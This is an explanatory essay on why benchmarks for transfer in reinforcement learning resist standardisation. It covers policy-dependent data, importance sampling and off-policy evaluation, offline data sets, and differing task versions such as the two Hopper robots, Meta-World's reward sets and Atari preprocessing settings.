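# Why benchmarks for transfer in reinforcement learning are hard to standardise

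## Reinforcement learning, transfer and the parts of a benchmark

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Transfer means using what an agent learned on some tasks to learn or perform better on others. For example, a robot that has practised opening cupboard doors should need less practice to open drawers. A benchmark for transfer is a shared test that measures how much the earlier learning helps.

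Researchers have long wanted such a test. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, observed that supervised learning (learning from examples labelled with the correct answers) and even transfer between classification problems had shared test sets, but transfer in reinforcement learning had none. Many test environments have appeared since, but Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, found that robotics benchmarks still rarely specify which tasks are for prior training and which are for testing.

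### Agent, environment and reward

The agent might be a program that controls a robot arm in front of a closed drawer. Many times a second, it receives an observation, which consists of the joint angles and perhaps a camera image, and picks an action, such as a voltage for each motor. The environment then returns a new observation and a single number, the reward, and the loop repeats.

The environment is the program or physical system on the other side of this exchange, here either a simulator or the real arm and drawer. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto count even a robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. Two laboratories that use the same drawer but different arms therefore have different environments.

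The usual mathematical description of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. Sutton and Barto combine the last two into one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent took action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a half-open drawer is not a full state, because it doesn't show whether the drawer is moving. Robots usually observe only part of the state (no camera shows the friction in the drawer's rails), and theorists call this case a partially observable MDP. The agent usually starts without knowing the transition rule or the reward function and learns about them only by acting.

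Suppose the reward is −1 for every step until the drawer stands 20 centimetres open, and the attempt ends at that point or after 200 steps. Each attempt is called an episode, and its total reward is the return. An arm that opens the drawer in 60 steps has a return of −60, and one that never opens it gets −200. Many algorithms use a discounted return, which multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, the returns for the same two episodes are about −45 and −87, so papers can report different numbers for the same behaviour if they discount differently.

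An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and the agent learns by changing this policy to increase the expected return. A learning curve plots the return against the amount of interaction with the task. For the drawer, the curve might stay near −200 for the first few hundred episodes, because an arm that moves at random rarely grasps the handle, then climb steeply and level off around −60. When the climb begins depends heavily on chance, so researchers repeat the training with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's randomness.

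A task is an environment together with a reward, a starting condition and an ending rule, which affects what the agent learns. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source library that gives environments a common programming interface and distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. Termination happens when the environment reaches an end state, such as the drawer being open. Truncation happens when the episode reaches a time limit. After termination there is no reward left to collect, so a learning algorithm should value whatever follows at zero, but after truncation it should estimate what the agent could still have collected. Code that confuses the two would treat an arm still reaching for the handle at step 199 of 200 as one step from the end of its penalties, and so as well placed as an arm about to finish opening the drawer. OpenAI Gym, the library's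 widely used predecessor, did not clearly distinguish termination from truncation.

### Source task, target task and scratch learner

The simplest case of transfer has two tasks. The agent first learns the source task, here the cupboard door, and researchers measure the benefit on the target task, the drawer. Lazaric (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the process as two functions. A transfer algorithm takes knowledge from the source tasks, plus any available knowledge of the target, and returns something reusable: recorded experience, a way of representing the problem, or starting values for the learner. A learning algorithm then combines this with data from the target task and returns a solution, such as a policy.

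Remove the first function and what remains is the scratch learner, the comparison agent that learns the target task with no earlier training. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same point from the other side, by treating ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case of transfer in which the source information is the empty set. (Vocabulary is a nuisance in this literature. Zhu and colleagues use "task", "domain" and "MDP" interchangeably, while Lazaric keeps "environment" for a whole family of tasks with a probability distribution over them.)

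A gain from transfer is defined only relative to the scratch learner. Suppose that after 500 episodes on the drawer, the arm with cupboard experience averages a return of −80 and the scratch learner averages −140. The experience has raised average return by 60 points. After 5,000 episodes, both may average −60, leaving no gain. The several measures in use differ in how they treat such a case.

The gain can also be negative. A robot arm that has learned to open a cupboard door, which swings in an arc, may pull a drawer in an arc too, jam it, and do worse than the scratch learner for quite some time. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, define negative transfer as doing worse than a learner with only target data, under the same target budget. This adaptation budget is the interaction or demonstrations that an agent may use on the target task before it is scored. He and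 Xu also count computation and human time.

In zero-shot transfer, the training budget on the target task is zero, so the policy trained on the source task is tested on the drawer before it learns anything there. Source training still takes resources. A learner trained from scratch is of little use as a comparison because, with no budget, it has learned nothing. For zero-shot claims, He and Xu instead accept a comparison with the same system without the transfer mechanism, run under the same protocol.

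With a larger budget, the agent continues learning on the target. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on eight tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The researchers trained an agent on one task for a million steps, copied its networks into a new agent for another task, and trained that agent for 500,000 more steps. They ran each of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks with ten seeds. Their average covers 54 pairs because they left out the two transfers between "stair" and "slide", which share a reward function and differ only in the layout of the ground. Another group might reasonably have included them. During source training, the agents had also received the rewards of the other seven tasks as auxiliary signals, so the target was not entirely new to them. A benchmark would need a rule on whether to allow this, and that rule could change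 the ranking of methods.

Continual learning replaces the pair of source and target tasks with a sequence. The drawer is a target for what the arm learned on the cupboard and a source for whatever comes next, and the agent has to keep its old skills while it acquires new ones. Zhu and colleagues consider this harder than ordinary transfer, because the agent cannot foresee the coming tasks and may have to detect for itself that the task has changed. In the case Lazaric describes, source and target are not sharply divided because the task itself drifts, as it would if the drawer's rails slowly wore out. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for tests of different abilities. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes predefined task sequences on which some methods rely on a signal at each change of task, while another, CLEAR, learns without one.

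### What a transfer agent would have to do alone

Most demonstrations of transfer leave part of the work to a person. Taylor and Stone list three steps that a fully autonomous agent would have to perform:

1. Given a target task, select a suitable source task or set of source tasks.
2. Learn how the source and target tasks are related.
3. Transfer the knowledge effectively from source to target.

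For the drawer, the first step means preferring cupboard doors to, say, stacking blocks. The second step, working out how the tasks correspond, is harder than it sounds. Taylor and Stone's *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which a team of keepers tries to hold the ball against a team of takers. With three keepers and two takers, 13 numbers describe the state and the keeper with the ball has three possible actions. Adding one player to each side raises these to 19 numbers and four actions, so the old policy does not fit the new task until a person or an algorithm works out which quantities correspond. Even actions with the same label may not correspond. In an example from Taylor and Stone's 2009 survey, a car has the actions "Forward" and "Backward" in both tasks but faces the opposite way in the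 second, so each action has the reverse effect.

In 2009 no method could robustly choose a source task, work out how it corresponds to the target task, and transfer knowledge between them. The first step is still an open problem. Among the robot-control methods they reviewed, He and Xu found no validated general way to predict whether a given transfer will succeed. Taylor and Stone doubted that full autonomy was worth having, because a human is usually involved and because it is unclear why past knowledge should help if the target task could be anything. That seems right about practice, but it leaves a difficulty for benchmarks. A test that supplies a well-chosen source task and the correspondence between the tasks examines only the third step, so a method could score very well on it without being able to do the first two.

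### Environment, protocol and score

Splitting a benchmark into its environment, protocol and score is useful because laboratories can agree on one of them and differ on the others.

Software has standardised the environment more than any other part of a benchmark. Every Gymnasium environment has one command that starts an episode and another that carries out an action, and it specifies in advance which observations and actions are possible. By convention, its version number goes up whenever its behaviour changes. Even so, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) calls on researchers to state explicitly how the formal MDP maps onto the benchmark they run, and He and Xu cite work in which the software between a robot benchmark and the policy dropped or reordered parts of the observation without producing an error.

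The protocol is the set of rules on what an agent may train on, for how long, and how the result is scored. A library of environments does not specify these rules. For the drawer, the protocol might allow a million training steps on three cupboard doors and 50,000 on the drawer, and require ten random seeds and a comparison with a tuned agent trained from scratch for the same 50,000 drawer steps.

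Existing benchmarks differ widely in what their scores measure. According to the comparison in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), the ML protocols of Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, test adaptation to held-out tasks from a few examples. Continual World, which presents tasks in sequence, reports average success, forgetting and forward transfer, which is the effect of earlier tasks on learning later ones. Success rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not interchangeable.

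Standardising a benchmark means fixing all three parts tightly enough that different laboratories' results can be compared. Suppose one laboratory reports that its arm opens the drawer in 80 of 100 attempts, and another reports 65. If the first allows 200 steps per attempt and the second allows 100, the same policy could produce both results if 15 of its successes came after step 100. A reader who sees only the success rates will conclude that the first laboratory has the better method.

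Comparisons within one laboratory are better controlled. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 robot-learning papers and judged that in 145 of them the reported comparison isolated the effect of the transferred knowledge. Only 15 of those 145 also reported both the number of trials or seeds and the spread of the results. He and Xu found no replications of any of the 185 claims, counting as a replication only a re-run of the same comparison, under closely similar conditions, by a group with no author in common. The papers were hand-picked and one person did most of the grading, so these proportions are not reliable estimates for the whole field. Still, finding no replications among so many papers suggests that laboratories seldom check each other's results.

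Four obstacles make benchmarks for transfer in reinforcement learning hard to standardise. An agent's actions affect the data it learns from, so researchers cannot share a fixed data set as the test. They also have not agreed on how to decide whether two tasks are the same or how to measure the gain from transfer. Some domains lack an adequate simulator, so laboratories must share or copy hardware to compare results. Finally, every comparison requires interaction with an environment, which takes computing time in simulation, while on a physical robot it takes hours and supervision and causes wear.

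## Why a fixed data set cannot serve as the common test

In 2009, Taylor and Stone gave the Machine Learning Repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) as an example of a shared test. This collection of standard data sets had helped supervised learning to grow, but reinforcement learning had no equivalent, even for work that did not involve transfer. Some researchers were working towards a common programming interface and a set of benchmark tasks for ordinary reinforcement learning, but nobody had proposed the same for transfer.

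A supervised data set fixes both the inputs and the correct answers. Every classifier tested on a set of 10,000 labelled photographs receives the same photographs, and the right label for one doesn't depend on how the classifier labelled the one before. Now suppose a laboratory publishes recordings of its robot arm making 10,000 attempts to open a drawer, and another laboratory wants to use them to score a policy that pulls twice as hard. The researchers need to know how the drawer responds to the harder pull, and the recordings show this only if the first laboratory's arm sometimes pulled that hard.

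### The argument from policy-dependent data

A short version of the argument comes from Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, who note that evaluators usually turn to simulators instead of fixed data sets. (Unlimited simulator data brings a danger of its own, environment overfitting, in which designers fit an algorithm to the test environment at the expense of others.) They make the argument only for agents that learn while interacting. They set aside batch reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data and now usually goes by the name of offline reinforcement learning. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

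1. A fixed data set can serve as the common test only if laboratories can work out the score of any policy from it.
2. A policy's score is its expected return, which depends on the observations and rewards that follow its own actions.
3. A log contains only the observations and rewards that followed the actions of the policy that made it.
4. A policy that acts differently will try actions and reach states that are missing from the log.
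5. Laboratories therefore cannot score such a policy from the log. They have to share something that responds to any action, which means a running environment.

Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Foundations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that earlier learning changes both the policy a reinforcement learner starts with and the data it then collects, on which all its later learning depends. A robot arm that has practised on cupboard doors may grasp a drawer handle in 60 of its first 100 episodes, while an arm learning from scratch manages it in two. The arms then differ in skill and also have very different experience to learn from.

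The argument is weakest where it infers that laboratories cannot score a policy because some actions and states are missing from the log. A log made by a similar policy may contain nearly everything they need, and statistical methods can fill some of the gaps. So it matters how quickly a log becomes less useful as the new policy diverges from the old one.

### Importance sampling and the length of an episode

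Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the agent has two actions (pull and push), and the policy that made the log chose each with equal probability at every step. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible action sequences, all equally likely, so a log of 10,000 episodes has roughly a 1% chance of containing any given one. For a 95% chance, the laboratory would have to record about 3.1 million episodes.

Importance sampling is the standard way to reuse the episodes that the log does contain. It gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce and less to the others. If β is the policy that made the log and π is the policy under evaluation, the weight of an episode of T steps is a product of T ratios:

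w = π(a₀ | s₀)/β(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁)/β(a_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁)

The estimated return of π is the average of each logged episode's return multiplied by its weight. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the estimate doesn't require them. It is correct on average as long as β has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

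Being correct on average is of little use here. Suppose the policy π always follows one fixed sequence of 20 actions, which always opens the drawer for a return of 1, so the true value of π is 1. Every logged step that matches the sequence contributes a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and every mismatch contributes 0. An episode therefore has a weight of 2^20 = 1,048,576 if it matches throughout and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 logged episodes, the estimate will be 0 about 99 times in 100, and about 105 nearly all the rest of the time.

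Less extreme policies are easier to score, but scoring them still gets harder as episodes get longer. If π pulls with probability p at every step, the average squared ratio for one step is 2(p² + (1 − p)²). Because the ratios multiply, the variance of the weight over T steps is this number raised to the power T, minus 1.

| Probability that π pulls | Variance, 10 steps | Variance, 20 steps | Variance, 40 steps |
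|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the log) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 19,800 | 392 million |
| 1.0 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 1.1 trillion |

If every 20-step episode earned a return of 1, an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 would need about 120 logged episodes for the policy with p = 0.6 and about two million for the one with p = 0.9. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of horizon (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025, *STITCH-OPE*). The drawer task from the previous section allows 200 steps, so it could need far more episodes.

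Logged data are much more useful when each episode has only one decision, because there are no importance weights to multiply across steps. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares estimators on one-off allocation decisions. Where the true outcomes were available, the median relative error was about 0.057 for importance weighting and about 0.03 for methods that also fit a model of the outcomes.

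*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that the choice of logging policy strongly affects the accuracy of estimates, even when the estimator stays the same. In one example, the policy under evaluation picks evenly among the ten actions most likely to earn a reward, and a log that samples high-reward actions more often gives tighter estimates. The designers of a public benchmark can't tailor a log this way because they don't know which policies other laboratories will submit.

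### Offline data sets

The obvious objection is that reinforcement learning now has plenty of standard data sets. Two collections from 2020, D4RL and RL Unplugged, established the practice of using them, and *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) describes both. For simulated walking robots, D4RL has separate logs from random, mediocre and expert policies, as well as mixtures of these logs. For a simulated robot hand, it includes human demonstrations. The control data in RL Unplugged come from agents during training and include both successful and failed episodes.

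Fixed data sets standardise what the algorithm learns from, but usually not the test, because researchers still score the finished policy by running it in a simulator. Robot benchmarks that give every laboratory the same demonstrations generally work this way too.

The pattern holds for newer collections such as OGBench, which has 85 data sets across eight types of environment. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) uses it alongside D4RL and describes the two as equally widely used. OGBench's designers built it for agents that can pursue different goals. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) explains that each environment comes with five evaluation goals, and that researchers relabel the stored steps with rewards for whichever goal they want to test. Researchers can therefore use one log for five tasks, which is attractive for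 work on transfer, but this works only because a new goal changes nothing except the reward. If a drawer in the environment became heavier, the recorded movements would be wrong, and relabelling the rewards could not correct them.

Minari is probably the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to the UCI repository. It provides a standard format and a programming interface for offline data sets, and it hosts remade versions of the D4RL data sets, whose original code is no longer actively maintained. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 data sets, taken from Minari or made with its scripts. They tested each policy by running it for 100 episodes, about 16 million in all. Minari can rebuild the environment behind each data set, but for Atari games it sometimes left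 out processing steps such as resizing the image, and the researchers had to recover these from the scripts that had generated the data. Without these steps, the observations in the test would have differed from those the policy had learned on.

Offline benchmarks for continual learning also depend on a simulator. In *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks*, Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas (2025) released 2,800 recorded trajectories from ten hours of human play in 16 video-game mazes. An agent learns from the recordings of one maze after another. But to compute forward transfer, they run agents in the mazes and compare success rates with and without the earlier learning. *TSN-Affinity* (2026) trains agents on stored expert play from a sequence of Atari games and then runs each agent for 20 episodes per game. It also replays the expert's recorded actions in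 the simulator to check that the return matches the one in the data.

A fixed data set can test only one of the two effects that Wulfmeier and colleagues describe. An agent that learns only from a fixed log cannot use its earlier learning to collect better data, so the benchmark measures only how much that learning helps it use data that somebody else collected. Fixing the data does have advantages. Experiments take fewer resources to repeat, and one source of luck is removed, since no learner can get a good episode by chance that the others don't.

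The results also depend on who or what produced the recorded behaviour. Omi and colleagues grouped their 57 continuous-control data sets by the source of that behaviour and ranked the algorithms separately for each source. ACT came first on human data, BCQ on data from scripted controllers, and IQL, by most measures, on data from agents trained with reinforcement learning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, the average agreement between sources was about 0.17, against about 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Most of the groups contain only four to eight data sets, so the individual rankings are noisy, but the lower agreement between sources suggests that the source matters as well. The choice of data sets mattered even without sorting by source. In about 24% of random selections of 12 data sets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came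 first on both of the study's summary measures.

The contrast with UCI has narrowed since 2009 but has not disappeared. Laboratories can now download standard training data for reinforcement learning and software that runs the matching environments. Wulfmeier and colleagues judged in 2023 that standardisation had improved considerably but that the core of the problem remained, partly because evaluation still requires interaction. For continual learning, *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found no single ideal benchmark and called a comprehensive standard an ongoing challenge.

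### Scoring policies from the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. If it were accurate enough, a benchmark could consist of a log of such data and a scoring program, and the argument above would fail. One approach is importance sampling. Another fits a model of the environment to the log and runs the policy inside it, but small errors in the model compound over a long episode.

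Fitted Q-evaluation learns from single logged steps. It trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in state s and following the evaluated policy afterwards. For each logged step, with reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action the evaluated policy would choose in s′. Repeated passes over the log carry information about later rewards back to earlier steps. The method can therefore score a sequence of actions that never occurs in full in the log, as long as the log contains each of its steps.

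Whether the log contains them depends on the task. If the state in the 20-step example is the number of steps taken so far, each combination of state and action occurs in half of all episodes, and a log of 100 episodes has about 50 examples of each. If the task instead works like a combination lock, where one wrong action ends the episode, only one episode in 524,288 reaches the last step, so fitted Q-evaluation has almost no data from that step.

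Fu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how accurate these methods are. For each task they supplied a log and between 10 and 96 policies of varying quality. Each method estimated every policy's value from the log alone, and the researchers compared the estimates with true values that they obtained by running each policy for at least 1,000 episodes. None of the methods came close to perfect accuracy on any measure. The rank correlation between estimated and true values, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking, was 0.69 on the tasks from RL Unplugged and 0.25 on those from D4RL.

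The difference probably comes largely from how closely the policies resembled the data. For the RL Unplugged tasks, the researchers had trained the policies on the same log that they used for scoring. For D4RL, most of the policies came from separate training with live interaction, and some of the logs covered only a narrow range of behaviour. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) provides similar evidence. For two algorithms that keep the policy close to the one that made the data, log-based estimates ranked policies with a correlation above 0.9 on most tasks, while for a third algorithm without that constraint the ranking was poor on the hardest tasks. A transfer benchmark looks more like the D4RL case, because its entrants have already learned behaviour from other tasks.

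Newer methods do much better under favourable conditions. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combined fitted Q-evaluation with a pretrained vision model to evaluate robot policies that act from camera images. On four sets of simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, its estimates of discounted return were off by 2% to 6%. Three rival methods, which run the policy inside a learned video model, were off by more than 50% on the set with the longest episodes. On a real arm that stacked blocks, RoboFQE's average error was 7.5%, although none of the three policies tested had contributed to the log.

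These strong results may well be good enough for choosing among candidate policies inside one laboratory, but they are weaker support for a common test of transfer. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts five subtasks in a row, the method predicted an average of 3.61 completed subtasks when the true figure was 4.32. The shortfall grew for later subtasks because the log had fewer examples of the situations in which they begin. Deng and colleagues also state that they have not established whether the method can reliably rank policies on tasks absent from the log, and a transfer benchmark has to measure performance on new tasks. A log from the target task would help, but its designers would again have to guess which behaviour to include.

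Estimates made from a fixed data set also need to be checked. Deng and colleagues know that their errors are small because they ran the policies, for 200 episodes each in simulation and 100 per task on the real arm. In a very small problem, evaluators can calculate the true value instead, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does for a model of home visits with five states. Nobody can do that for a robot with a camera. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) sensibly uses a log-based score as a diagnostic during development and bases its main claims on rollouts in a simulator.

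Estimation errors would do more harm in a public ranking. Fu and colleagues found that one version of fitted Q-evaluation severely overestimated poor policies on some tasks. If a contest were scored from the log, a policy might win only because its estimate was the most inflated.

### Fixed prompts with automatic checkers

Reinforcement learning for language models seems to use a fixed data set after all. A typical training set contains mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes a solution, and a program compares its final answer with the stored one and returns a reward of 1 or 0. In the previous section's terms, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition rule adds that token to the text. This environment is simple enough for a laboratory to publish in full as a file of problems and a short checking program.

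A set of prompts with a checker can be used as a test in much the same way as a supervised data set, because every model receives the same problems and the same program marks the answers. The checker can mark any answer, including one that no model has produced before, whereas a log records outcomes only for the actions that its own policy took. Laboratories still have to agree on details such as how many attempts to allow and how long an answer may be.

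Prompts are only half of a training data set, because the model generates the solutions it learns from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) accordingly divides one common training method into a rollout phase, which collects data, and an optimisation phase. Suppose the trainer samples 16 solutions to each problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If earlier training has raised its success rate to one in ten, the chance is 81%. With the first model, the trainer will usually get 16 failures and no reward to learn from. Two laboratories that start from identical prompts with different models can thus end up with very different training data, for the same reason as the two robot arms.

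The resemblance to a data set weakens further when the model acts over many steps in software. To repair a bug, for example, a model might open a file, edit a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. The checker can stay the same, since it only runs a fixed set of tests on the final code. But each error message depends on the earlier edits, and a transcript of another model's attempt contains only the messages that followed that model's edits. To score a new model, a laboratory therefore needs a working copy of the code, the programming language and all the installed packages, in the right versions. Bundling these is far easier than copying a robot. If the task also involves a live website, even a perfect bundle is not enough, because the site may change between one laboratory's run and the next.

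## When two environments count as the same task

Laboratories that share running environments need to know when two environments count as the same task. Strictly, any change to the environment, reward, starting condition or ending rule makes a new task. In practice, researchers often rely on weaker signs, such as a shared programming interface or name, but neither is enough to show that two tasks are the same.

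### Interface, name and exact match

Gymnasium is now the usual interface, though there are alternatives, including the one that comes with the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. A standard interface is useful because it lets one learning program run on very different problems. That also means a shared interface is weak evidence that two environments are the same task. Gymnasium's own collection includes both blackjack and simulated walking robots.

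*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what a designer should specify beyond the basic commands, including the units of the observations and how much history they contain, the limits on actions, the reward definition, the rules for ending an episode, and the test scenarios. Two drawer environments could both follow the Gymnasium interface and still differ on all of these points.

Changing only the rule for ending an episode can change which behaviour is best. Towers and colleagues describe a car that must complete a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because nothing after the line counts. If the episode is truncated there instead, the learner behaves as though the race continued and drives more cautiously at the end.

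Theorists have an exact test of sameness called bisimulation, which Taylor and Stone discuss as a possible guard against negative transfer. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to equivalent states. By this test, a drawer with 1% more friction in its rails is a different problem. Taylor and Stone think the test may be too strict, since states either match or don't, and it can be slow to compute.

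Looser measures give a degree of similarity instead, but a high degree doesn't guarantee that transfer will help. Taylor and Stone describe two corridors that both end in a choice between north and south, and that differ only in which direction leads to the reward. The best policies differ in a single state, yet an agent that uses one corridor's best policy in the other will miss the reward every time.

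### Two robots called Hopper

OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite each include a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which has to hop forward without falling over. Both use the MuJoCo physics simulator. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether algorithms that do well on one version also do well on the other.

The Gym robot has a torso, thigh, leg and foot, connected by three motorised hinges. It earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques, and the episode ends if it falls. The DeepMind robot has an extra link in its torso and therefore a fourth joint. Its reward is always between 0 and 1 per step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps whether or not the robot falls.

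The rules for ending an episode strongly affect what an untrained robot experiences. Suppose the robot falls after 100 steps and cannot get up. In 500,000 steps of training, it gets 5,000 fresh starts in the Gym version but only 500 in the DeepMind version, where it spends nine-tenths of each episode on the floor, earning no reward.

Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms from scratch on each version, with 30 seeds. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns directly from its experience. The other two, MBPO and ALM, also learn a model of the environment and train partly on the model's predictions. SAC learned the Gym task but struggled with the DeepMind one. MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on the DeepMind version. The researchers used the published settings for each algorithm, and moderate tuning did not fix the failures of MBPO and ALM. A laboratory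 that tested on only one suite would therefore recommend or reject the model-based methods depending on which suite it chose.

To test whether the difference in ending rules explains the failures, Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version with early termination switched off. SAC and ALM earned about as much as before, and only MBPO did worse. Early termination may therefore explain part of MBPO's failure, but it doesn't explain ALM's. The study did not vary the extra joint and the reward separately, so the cause remains unknown. Some model-based methods do succeed on the DeepMind Hopper, and the researchers note that a later one, TD-MPC2, performs strongly there.

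They also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that learns skills without any reward. It trains the robot to behave differently enough in each skill that a second network can identify which one it is using. The skills can then be a starting point for later tasks. In the original work, DIAYN learned varied movements on the Gym Hopper. On the DeepMind version, the robot mostly learned to move into a distinctive pose and stay there, since still poses are easy to tell apart. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether DIAYN produces movements worth transferring, depending on which version they used.

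The choice of version can also distort the measured gain from transfer. Suppose a method that combines MBPO with earlier training gets a return of 100 on the DeepMind Hopper. The gain is 100 when the baseline is MBPO trained from scratch, which gets a return of zero, but there is no gain if the baseline is a SAC agent trained from scratch that also reaches 100.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found the same pattern beyond a single robot. It compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 from the DeepMind suite, with six seeds per task. MBPO is SAC plus training data that its learned model generates, so the comparison isolates the effect of those data. The generated data helped on the Gym tasks, but with identical settings MBPO never did better than a random policy on six of the 15 DeepMind tasks. ALM also failed on six DeepMind tasks but learned well once the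 researchers removed the generated data.

MBPO may fail on some DeepMind tasks partly because its learned models are less accurate there. Their prediction error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks, but above 100% on the DeepMind Hopper tasks and above 25% on the other tasks where MBPO failed. Several standard remedies brought no consistent improvement. By late 2024, other papers had cited MBPO about 1,000 times, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that reported testing it on the DeepMind suite.

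### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

The two Hoppers come from different suites, but a task can also change within one suite and keep its name. This happened in Meta-World, the set of 50 simulated manipulation tasks, when its developers replaced the reward functions some time after the first release. For the task of picking up an object and placing it at a target, the original reward rose from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step on success, while the new one runs from 0 to 10. Researchers usually report success rates instead of returns, so a reader cannot tell from the scores which rewards the agents learned from.

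*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reran several methods with both sets of rewards, using ten seeds. The table compares the methods' success rates on ten tasks with those in an earlier published comparison.

| Method | Published success rate | Rewards behind the published figure | Rerun, original rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | Original | 71.4% | 84.9% |
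| PaCo | 85.4% | New | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | New | 61.4% | 83.2% |

In the published comparison, Soft Modularization came last, 17 points behind MOORE. When all three methods learn from the same rewards, it comes first whichever set is used, though its lead over MOORE on the new rewards is small and could be noise. The published figure for PaCo has another problem, because McLean and colleagues list the score from PaCo's own paper as 71.6%, close to their own result.

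They could not reproduce the published result for a fourth method, PCGrad, getting a success rate of 70.5% instead of the reported 90%. They suspect that the original researchers used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. If so, nobody can check the published result by rerunning the experiment.

The rewards also affect some methods more than others, so no single conversion factor can correct the old scores. This is clearest in the part of Meta-World closest to transfer, where agents train on 10 or 45 tasks and then adapt to five new ones. One standard method, MAML, did about equally well with either set of rewards, but another, RL², did much worse with the original set, probably because it takes the raw reward as part of its input.

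The new release of Meta-World offers both sets of rewards as explicit options and uses the Gymnasium interface. McLean and colleagues also ask researchers to report which version they used and to run rival methods themselves instead of copying published numbers. This is sensible advice, but it means that laboratories still have to repeat one another's experiments, even with a widely used public benchmark.

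### Atari games and the formal problem

Even a game that never changes can yield several tasks. The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play Atari 2600 games through an emulator. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* shows that what researchers run doesn't match the description of each game as a Markov decision process in which the screen is the state, the joystick positions are the actions, and the emulator supplies the transitions.

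A single screen does not show the full state of a game, so most software gives the agent the last four images together. It also repeats each chosen action for four frames and merges the last two of those frames into one image. Changing either number has a large effect on the scores of DQN, a standard algorithm for these games. The games are better described as partially observable, and this processing only partly makes up for that. It matters for a benchmark whether the processing belongs to the agent or to the environment, because laboratories may change their own agents freely but not the shared task.

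Other settings change the remaining parts of the formal problem:

- **Actions:** The full set has 18 joystick actions, but most software offers only those that have distinct effects in a given game, such as eight in Phoenix.
- **Starting condition:** The agent usually waits for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it begins to play.
- **Reward:** Many researchers limit every reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.
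- **Ending rule:** In games with several lives, an episode can end when the player loses one life or only when the game is over.

Common software libraries differ on whether losing a life ends the episode. By default it does in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. An agent trained with the first pair learns to expect no further reward after losing a life, although the game goes on. So two laboratories can choose the same game, keep the default settings, and still train on different tasks. In the paper's experiments with DQN, changing this setting alone could substantially change performance.

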